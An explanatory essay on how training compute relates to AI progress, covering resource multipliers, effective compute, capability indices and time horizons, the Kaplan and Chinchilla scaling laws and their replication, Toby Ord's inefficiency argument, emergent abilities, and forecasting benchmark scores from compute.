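# How much compute drives AI progress, and why progress outran expectations

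## Compute, capability and what a resource multiplier means

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making or running an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that total has grown so quickly that researchers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times the compute of the model before, and each was noticeably better.

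Several observers concluded from such bills that progress would slow once developers could no longer afford to multiply their compute, but progress went faster than they expected. Knowing what developers use compute for and how people measure the results helps show where such a forecast can go wrong.

### Training a model and running it

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model works through a vast body of text and predicts, at each point, the next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error. Researchers call the average error the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or some other score, to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training compute. Until about 2023, the growth was in pre-training. The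 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the increase in pre-training from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of 1,000,000.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a computer program. A grader, often an automatic test, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI relied on this stage for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out long working before they answer. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), OpenAI reported using ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1.

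Inference means running the finished model. The developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody asks a question. One can partly substitute for the other, since a model tends to answer more questions correctly when it uses more inference compute on each. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares training to an employee's years of schooling and inference to the time the employee gets for each job. A model also runs while it practises in reinforcement learning, but that compute counts as training because it is used to change the model.

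Developers also use compute to test ideas, many of which never reach a released model. This experiment compute isn't counted in any model's training total, but it affects how quickly developers find better methods.

### Two questions in one word

Arguments about AI progress are full of multipliers, and the word blurs two quantities.

The resource multiplier is the factor by which a developer's resources must grow to achieve a given gain in capability with unchanged methods. If the gain takes ten times the compute, the resource multiplier is 10. A large value means that adding resources does little to improve capability. The speed-up factor is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in some stated earlier period, or under some other stated conditions. A speed-up factor of 2 means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. "A multiplier of ten" is therefore discouraging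 if it means a resource multiplier, but astonishing if it means a speed-up factor.

Progress can stay fast even when each step of capability takes much more compute than the last. If each step takes ten times the compute of the one before, with methods fixed, and training compute grows fivefold a year, a new step arrives about every 17 months. Fivefold a year is the growth rate since 2020 for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI.

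| Year | Training compute (start = 1) | Compute added during the year | Steps gained since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 2.8 |

The fourth year adds 125 times as much compute as the first and produces the same 0.7 of a step. A new step still arrives every 17 months because the budget also grows by a constant factor, although the third column alone could make progress look as if it were in trouble. In general, steps per year equal the logarithm of the yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the resource multiplier, here log 5 / log 10 = 0.7. With a resource multiplier of 100, progress would be just as steady but half as fast, at 0.35 steps a year.

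A large resource multiplier therefore does not by itself imply that progress will slow. With methods fixed, progress slows if compute starts to grow by a smaller factor each year, or if the resource multiplier is larger for later steps. If compute only doubled each year, the developer in the table would gain 0.3 steps a year, a speed-up factor of about 0.43 relative to the original case.

Nor does ten times the compute make progress ten times as fast. Hand this developer a single tenfold gift and it jumps one step ahead, then carries on at 0.7 steps a year as before. To double its pace for good, it would have to raise the growth of its compute from 5 times a year to 25 times. (Extra compute for experiments is a different matter, since it may speed up the search for better methods.)

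Rising costs weaken the optimistic view of compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5 times a year, so most of the growth in compute comes from spending more money, and a smaller part from better chips. Forethought acknowledges that building data centres this quickly is a remarkable logistical feat, but counts it as a cost.

### Effective compute

Real methods do not stand still. A better architecture, cleaner training data or a cleverer training procedure lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability is what Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on the subject, calls software progress. Any single change of method has a compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement under the old method. Multiply a model's actual training compute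 by the accumulated gain and the result is its effective compute. With the round numbers that Forethought took from Epoch AI in early 2025:

- Training compute: 4 times last year's.
- Methods: 3 times as efficient, so effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times last year's.

If each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, as in the table, growth in compute alone would bring 0.6 steps in such a year, and compute and better methods together would bring 1.08. Better methods thus supply a little over 40 per cent of the year's progress and speed it up by a factor of about 1.8. They don't change the resource multiplier. As Forethought points out, after a year of better methods every step takes a third as much compute, but the next step still takes ten times as much as the last.

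This calculation assumes that a given improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small and large models, but Epoch AI warns that some improvements are worth far more at large scale. If so, better methods can lower the resource multiplier after all. Redwood Research raises another complication, which is that companies also buy data and pay people to write thousands of practice tasks. This data improves the model without multiplying the value of each FLOP, and a company accumulates it by spending money, much as it accumulates chips. The inputs to the calculation are also uncertain. In May 2025, Redwood guessed that compute was growing 3.5 times a year and efficiency 4.5 times, which together multiply effective compute by about 16 a year.

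### What the two main yardsticks measure

A "step of capability" is easier to assume in a table than to measure, partly because benchmarks saturate. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, and it saturates when the best models all score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI stitches 41 benchmarks together into one scale, using the models that have taken more than one of them to work out which tests are harder. The underlying formula is

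expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ the S-shaped logistic curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer fits all the Cs, Ds and αs at once to the recorded scores, and two models can then sit on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

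As with an IQ test, the result measures a general tendency to do well across many tests, and the numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. The scale has no maximum, and it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch holds that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this. It argues that the equal spacing comes from the choice of the logistic curve, and that other curves that fit the scores just as well would space the models differently. The essay concedes that this objection alone is modest, since the broad picture would survive. A more serious objection is that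 people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the mix of tests changes along with the models, and a change in the mix can look like a change in the pace of progress.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3 it was around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them, using expert estimates where it lacks timings. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human task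 length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter.

The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish them much faster, so it does not show how long a model can work alone. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software work with clear success criteria. METR (2026), a post by one of the paper's main authors, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. It also gives a central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Doubling the horizon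 does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to need more human labour to fix.

Hours, unlike ECI points, have a true zero and can meaningfully double, but they are still not a unit of intelligence. The forum essay compares Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes in METR's later estimate, with its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one release would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. The essay suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder, in which case even steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in hours.

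The two measures largely agree. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on one chart and a steep exponential on the other. Both measures work well enough for ranking models. A speed-up factor also requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal amounts of progress, so it means little until the reader knows which scale was used.

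### Why costly progress looks like a straight line

The scale of the horizontal axis matters too. Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal additions, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. When the steps in the table above are plotted against compute, the curve flattens almost immediately on an ordinary compute axis, but the same figures form a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic one.

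OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024 with charts that showed accuracy on a mathematics contest climbing steadily with training compute and with inference compute. The charts put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, and Forethought points out that the steady climb hides an exponential increase in compute. It also notes that such charts are unusual. The familiar chart of Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes explosive growth look modest. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes progress look more impressive. In early results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, the expensive setting used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of the cheapest o1 setting, but the chart shows that gap as three even intervals. The expensive setting cost about $3,000 to do a task that an untrained person would do for $3.

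A straight line like this is also weak evidence that a method is clever. Researchers got similar lines over most of the range just by running a language model on the same problems up to thousands of times and keeping the best answer.

AI progress can be fast even though each improvement takes a large increase in compute. When compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so a capability trend that is a straight line against log compute is also a straight line against time. The line shows the pace of progress when plotted against years and the compute required when plotted against FLOP. In Forethought's account, progress is impressive per year but poor per unit of resource, and developers accepted the poor returns because they had a great deal of room to raise spending and the prize was very large.

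Room to scale up compute eventually runs out, and newer forms of training looked likely to use it up sooner. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered money for a good explanation of why reinforcement learning had not already caused the slowdown that people expected from it. This is part of the broader question of why progress has not slowed if each step takes several times as much compute as the last.

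## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

The first systematic measurements of the effects of extra compute were measurements of loss, and much of the later pessimism stems from them. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 3 if it was 1 in 20, and about 6 if it was 1 in 400. Researchers average the loss over a long text and report it in nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

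### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Their text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens up to the whole collection. Whichever resource was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

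L = (X₀ / X)^α,

where X is the amount of the scarce resource, X₀ a constant and α the exponent. Under such a law, multiplying the resource by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

| Scarce resource | Exponent α | Loss after doubling the resource | Increase needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% of before | about 9,000 times |
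| Training tokens | 0.095 | 94% of before | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 97% of before | about 1,000,000 times |

Prediction error, or loss, fell smoothly as training compute grew over many orders of magnitude, and the details of a network's design hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This regularity was exciting because a developer could train a few small models and estimate how well a large one would perform.

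The compute exponent assumes that the developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go toward a bigger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

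The same paper is the source of a rule of thumb for training compute. For every token it reads, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP for N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Over D tokens the total is therefore

training compute ≈ 6ND.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-examined how to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the best model size for each. Third, they fitted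 a formula to all the results. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, against 0.73 in Kaplan's work. A developer with more compute should therefore increase parameters and tokens by about the same factor.

DeepMind then tested the prediction by training one large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as many. It beat Gopher on nearly every test, so training a smaller model on more data used compute more efficiently.

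Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the large error in Kaplan's estimate to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the parameters are as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and most of their models were small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the error mainly to the team leaving out the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. That table is a negligible part of a large model but can be much of a small one, so leaving it out distorted the trend at the sizes the team studied.

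Hoffmann's fitted formula is the one that people usually mean by "the Chinchilla law":

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters (N), and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text (D). Only these two terms shrink with more parameters and text, so their sum is the part of the loss that can be removed. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

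As an example, the table starts with Chinchilla, then multiplies both its parameters and its tokens by ten, and then by ten again.

| | Chinchilla | Both × 10 | Both × 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters N | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Tokens D | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Size penalty, A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
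| Data penalty, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Removable loss | 0.247 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Total loss, with E = 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.752 |

Each step multiplies the compute by 100 and halves the removable part of the loss, shown in the second row from the bottom. The total loss, in the bottom row, falls by about 6 per cent in the first step and a little over 3 per cent in the next, so progress seems to be fading out if you look only at that row.

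### How firm the numbers are

The constants in that example turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. Their best fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

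The original Chinchilla fit had two errors. The team rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The published formula implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was ideal for a model like Chinchilla, but the team had used 20, and its other two methods agreed with 20. The re-fitted formula agrees with those two methods.

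The overall recommendation therefore stands, but with far less precision than the original paper claimed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalyzed the same chart with a more exact method and again found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.50, but with a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues can only place the best ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

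With the re-fitted constants, the first step of the worked example lowers the total loss by 4.4 per cent instead of 6.3, and the removable part by 56 per cent instead of 50. These results are similar, but the difference in the floor matters more. The floor is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the re-fit, a gap as large as the entire reduction in loss that the example gained from 100 times the compute. Chinchilla had 0.25 nats left to remove according to the original fit, and 0.16 according to the re-fit.

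Work from 2026 also questions the shape of the formula. The Chinchilla law adds its two penalties, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that this benefit grows with model size. *Skaling* (2026) adds a link between size and data to the formula. On one large set of runs, this cut the error in predicting bigger models to about a third of Chinchilla's, though it barely helped with the most distant extrapolations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the two-variable Chinchilla formula fits poorly and has no theoretical basis, and favors having a neural network learn the relationship from the data.

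In all these versions of the scaling law, large increases in compute still bring small reductions in loss. The revisions change how the parts of the formula combine and how far the curve extends, which matters a great deal to anyone planning a very expensive training run. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also compares a power law with a floor against the best exponential curve. The power law's average squared error is about 11 times smaller when only model size varies and about 24 times smaller when only data varies.

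### Ord's case that this is inefficient scaling

In the Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord drew a gloomy conclusion from Kaplan's exponents. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. In Kaplan's own chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a million times. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem manageable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of the desired result, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord added that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times as much compute. He said another halving would take a million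 times more, and the one after that would probably be "game over".

The arithmetic is correct. The trouble is what it halves.

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the loss it predicts falls towards zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right and estimated where the formula must fail. Their equations began to contradict one another at a loss of about 1.7 and about 10²⁴ FLOP (give or take a factor of ten). Ord's next halving, from 3 to 1.5, would end beyond that point. Total loss is even more clearly the wrong thing to halve under the Chinchilla law, because half of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is 0.97, which is well below either estimate of the floor and so could not be reached with any amount of compute.

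Kaplan and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why this matters. Suppose someone adds random tokens to every passage in the test. No model can predict them, so every model's average loss rises by the same fixed amount, though none has become worse at language. With enough added noise, even a huge improvement in the model would barely reduce the total loss. They suggest that the distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might mean a large improvement in quality.

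The multiplier is far smaller when measured that way. If a developer always divides compute in the best proportion, the removable loss in the Chinchilla law is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power ab/(a + b). This exponent is about 0.15 with the original constants and 0.18 with the re-fitted ones, so halving the removable loss takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants or 50 times with the re-fitted ones. At the fivefold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI reports, a developer could halve the removable loss every two and a half to three years with no improvement in methods. A million-fold increase in compute would take more than eight and a half years.

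A power law with a floor bends away from a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Ord takes such a bend in the Chinchilla results as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law, but the bend doesn't support that point, because a floor would produce it too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* adds that leaving out the floor makes the exponents much too low, and Kaplan's exponents come from a formula that leaves it out.

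The floor gives only limited support for optimism, because nobody has observed it. E is extrapolated from models that were still improving, and it may reflect the limits of one kind of network trained on one collection of text as much as any real unpredictability of language. Each halving also still takes 50 times the compute. Ord's broad conclusion, that spending on compute yields small and shrinking improvements in loss per dollar, still holds after the correction, but the figure of a million does not apply to models near the floor.

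Another reply is that loss doesn't measure usefulness. Loss is a logarithm, so equal changes in loss correspond to equal ratios of probability. The fall from 6 to 3 that Ord describes as a mere halving raised the typical probability of the right token twentyfold, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Small changes also add up over a longer text. In the worked example, the loss falls by only 0.123 nats per token, but this makes the larger model's probability for a typical 100-token passage more than 200,000 times as high. The 6 per cent fall in loss and the 200,000-fold rise in probability are both legitimate descriptions of the same change, but neither shows whether anybody would pay for the better model.

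Ord accepts much of this, and his essay grants that real-world impact may scale far better than the technical measures. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum debate about his essays, Ben West cited two OpenAI charts in which compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. He suggested that value may grow exponentially along with costs. Ord believed the figures but doubted that the compute caused the revenue, because revenue would then have to rise in almost exact proportion to compute, even as training methods changed and other factors affected sales. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Ord's explanation seems better, given how few years the charts cover, but West's question remains open because nobody in the exchange had good data on how a model's value changes as it improves.

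Ord says in the same thread that he is neutral on whether the scaling laws will keep holding. He is concerned that developers cannot keep multiplying their inputs forever, and a formula for loss cannot predict how long they can continue.

### Where the laws stop applying

A scaling law describes the curve for one way of building models, so a developer that improves its methods can do better than the curve it measured last year. For example, *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) compares optimizers, the rules used to adjust a model's parameters during training. It fits several of them with the same exponents and a separate rescaling factor for each. Under this fit, changing the optimizer changes the loss reached with a given model size and dataset, but the returns to further scaling stay equally steep. Scaling laws also assume that models are trained competently. *Configuration-to-Performance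 Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula cannot predict the loss of a run with badly chosen settings.

The trends were similar across the kinds of text tested. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web collection and on computer code, and the best model size again grew roughly as the square root of compute. Kaplan's team found that as models improved on the kind of text they were trained on, they improved on other kinds in parallel. But the loss values themselves depend on the vocabulary and the text, so a model with a loss of 1.8 in one paper may not be better than a model with a loss of 1.9 in another.

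The supply of text is a harder limit. The first step in the worked example needs 14 trillion tokens and the second 140 trillion, and the formula assumes that nearly all of this text is new to the model. Hoffmann's runs used each piece of text less than once on average. When a developer runs short and repeats its data, the model can start to memorise the text instead of learning from it, and the Chinchilla law has no term for this. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds one. Its formula matches Chinchilla's when text is plentiful, and it gave better predictions in 16 of 18 tests on larger budgets or datasets. As data becomes more expensive relative to compute, its recommended plan shifts towards smaller models trained for more passes over a smaller dataset.

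Even with enough text, a scaling law can predict poorly outside the range of runs it was fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs that all had the same ratio of data to model size, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla form explained 78 per cent of the variation in the new runs, and Kaplan's form only 50 per cent. Developers have good reason to depart from the recommended ratio, since a smaller model trained for longer needs less compute to run.

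The worked example also extrapolates the law a long way, since its first step ends at nearly 20,000 times the largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets. The team had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and it noticed some curvature that its formula does not account for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls such a law a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. The million-fold range in Kaplan's charts is good evidence that loss falls smoothly, but weaker evidence about what happens over the next hundredfold increase.

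The formula's main limitation is that it doesn't predict any specific skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in what a model can do. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forum comment, says that only an information theorist cares about this kind of prediction error, and that scores on actual tasks jump around while the error falls smoothly. Chinchilla is a mild example of this mismatch. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. But it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

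## From lower error to higher scores and longer tasks

Chinchilla's uneven results on individual subjects show that a lower loss does not translate directly into better answers. The step from one to the other can be very steep. Most answers run to several tokens, and one wrong token often spoils the whole answer. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability qⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

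| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of the whole answer being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.357 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 90% |

Raising the probability of each correct token from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the loss by 0.095 nats and raises the share of correct answers from 35 to 90 per cent. That fall in loss is smaller than the 0.123 nats that Hoffmann's formula gave for a hundredfold increase in compute.

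The comparison is rough because a scaling law describes loss averaged over a whole body of text. The tokens that determine whether a sum or a line of code is correct are a small part of that text, and the loss on them may fall faster or slower than the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that this averaging hides much of the information that would help predict a model's score on a particular task.

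### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25 per cent by guessing, and mislabelled questions can keep even a perfect model below 100. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured the path between the two. The team, at Apple, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, it rescaled the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. With the ratio of data to model size held fixed, the score Q then followed

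−ln Q = A / F^α,

where F is the training compute and A and α are constants that differ from one benchmark to the next. This is a power law like Kaplan's, with the logarithm of the score in place of the loss.

Suppose α is such that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. Each tenfold increase then replaces the score with its square root. A score of 1 per cent rises to 10, 32, 56, 75, 87 and then 93 per cent, gaining 9, 22, 25, 19, 12 and 6 points. The gains shrink near the ceiling even though the same law holds throughout, so a benchmark that flattens there is poor evidence of a slowdown.

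### Sudden skills and the choice of metric

More compute may still improve a skill whose score has not yet risen from the bottom of the curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), typical examples are multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks, on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then do far better.

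Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers score the answers. The table above illustrates their point. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with nine correct tokens out of ten, so it stays near zero while the model improves steadily. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) similarly explains that a metric that behaves like xⁿ makes smooth progress look sudden, especially when researchers have tested only a few model sizes. The jump often disappears when the same answers are scored by the probability of each token.

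That reply does not settle every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the correct option is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice test, because a model also has to distinguish the correct option from the wrong ones. It makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which measures squared error in probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The smooth metric shows a large improvement from the first model to the second, although neither has learned anything about the subject. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes that changing the metric removes the jumps,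 and names modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as exceptions.

According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), critics of the mirage argument propose defining emergent abilities by pre-training loss instead of model size. They would call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. On this view, a skill appears once the loss drops below some threshold, whether the developer lowered it with a bigger model or with more text.

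Who is right matters less for the question of compute than it seems. A program that is 90 per cent correct is no use to somebody who wants a working one, so exact match is often the metric that counts in practice. Even a jump that comes entirely from the metric can be a real jump in usefulness. The mirage argument is still important for forecasters, because they may be able to see a skill developing on a smoother measure while the headline score is still at zero.

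### Can the loss predict the score?

If such warnings were reliable, a developer could forecast benchmark results before paying for a large training run. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional two-step procedure. Researchers first fit a curve from training compute to loss, then another from loss to benchmark score.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores improve predictably as loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a usable trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved and then declined, while another group's followed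 a clean trend. In another comparison, which of two training datasets came out better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on code.

The 39 per cent figure is somewhat low, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put S-shaped curves in the "breakthrough" category, even though a test with a floor and a ceiling should produce an S-shape. They did so because it is hard to tell from the flat part of an S where the steep part will begin.

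Krajewski and colleagues got better results by predicting scores directly from compute, without using the loss. They argue that the traditional procedure does worse because the errors of its two steps compound. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But a factor of 6.7 is small compared with the 70-fold steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At least one forecast over a wider range has succeeded. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of coding problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, though results on single problems sometimes worsened with scale.

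Work from 2026 explains part of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to evidence that loss tracks capability closely as long as the training data stays the same, even if the network design or vocabulary changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found this with small models of 14 to 600 million parameters. On every task it tested, all the runs fell on a single curve of score against loss. Loss stops tracking capability closely when the models compared were trained on different data, and frontier developers change their data all the time. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to extrapolate each task's history. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves.

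Forecasts therefore work fairly well for averages over many questions and for the next few-fold increase in compute, but badly for a particular skill that models do not yet have, which is what people most want to know about.

### How much ten times the compute has raised scores

Epoch AI has measured the link between compute and scores across models from many developers. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports two slopes:

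- **GPQA Diamond** (difficult science questions): about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, above 10²⁴ FLOP. Most models with less compute did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format.
- **MATH Level 5** (hard competition problems): about 17 points for each tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

With compute growing fivefold a year, these slopes amount to gains of about 8 and 12 points a year. Neither rate could last long, because six tenfold increases in compute, at 12 points each, would take a model from guessing to nearly full marks on GPQA Diamond.

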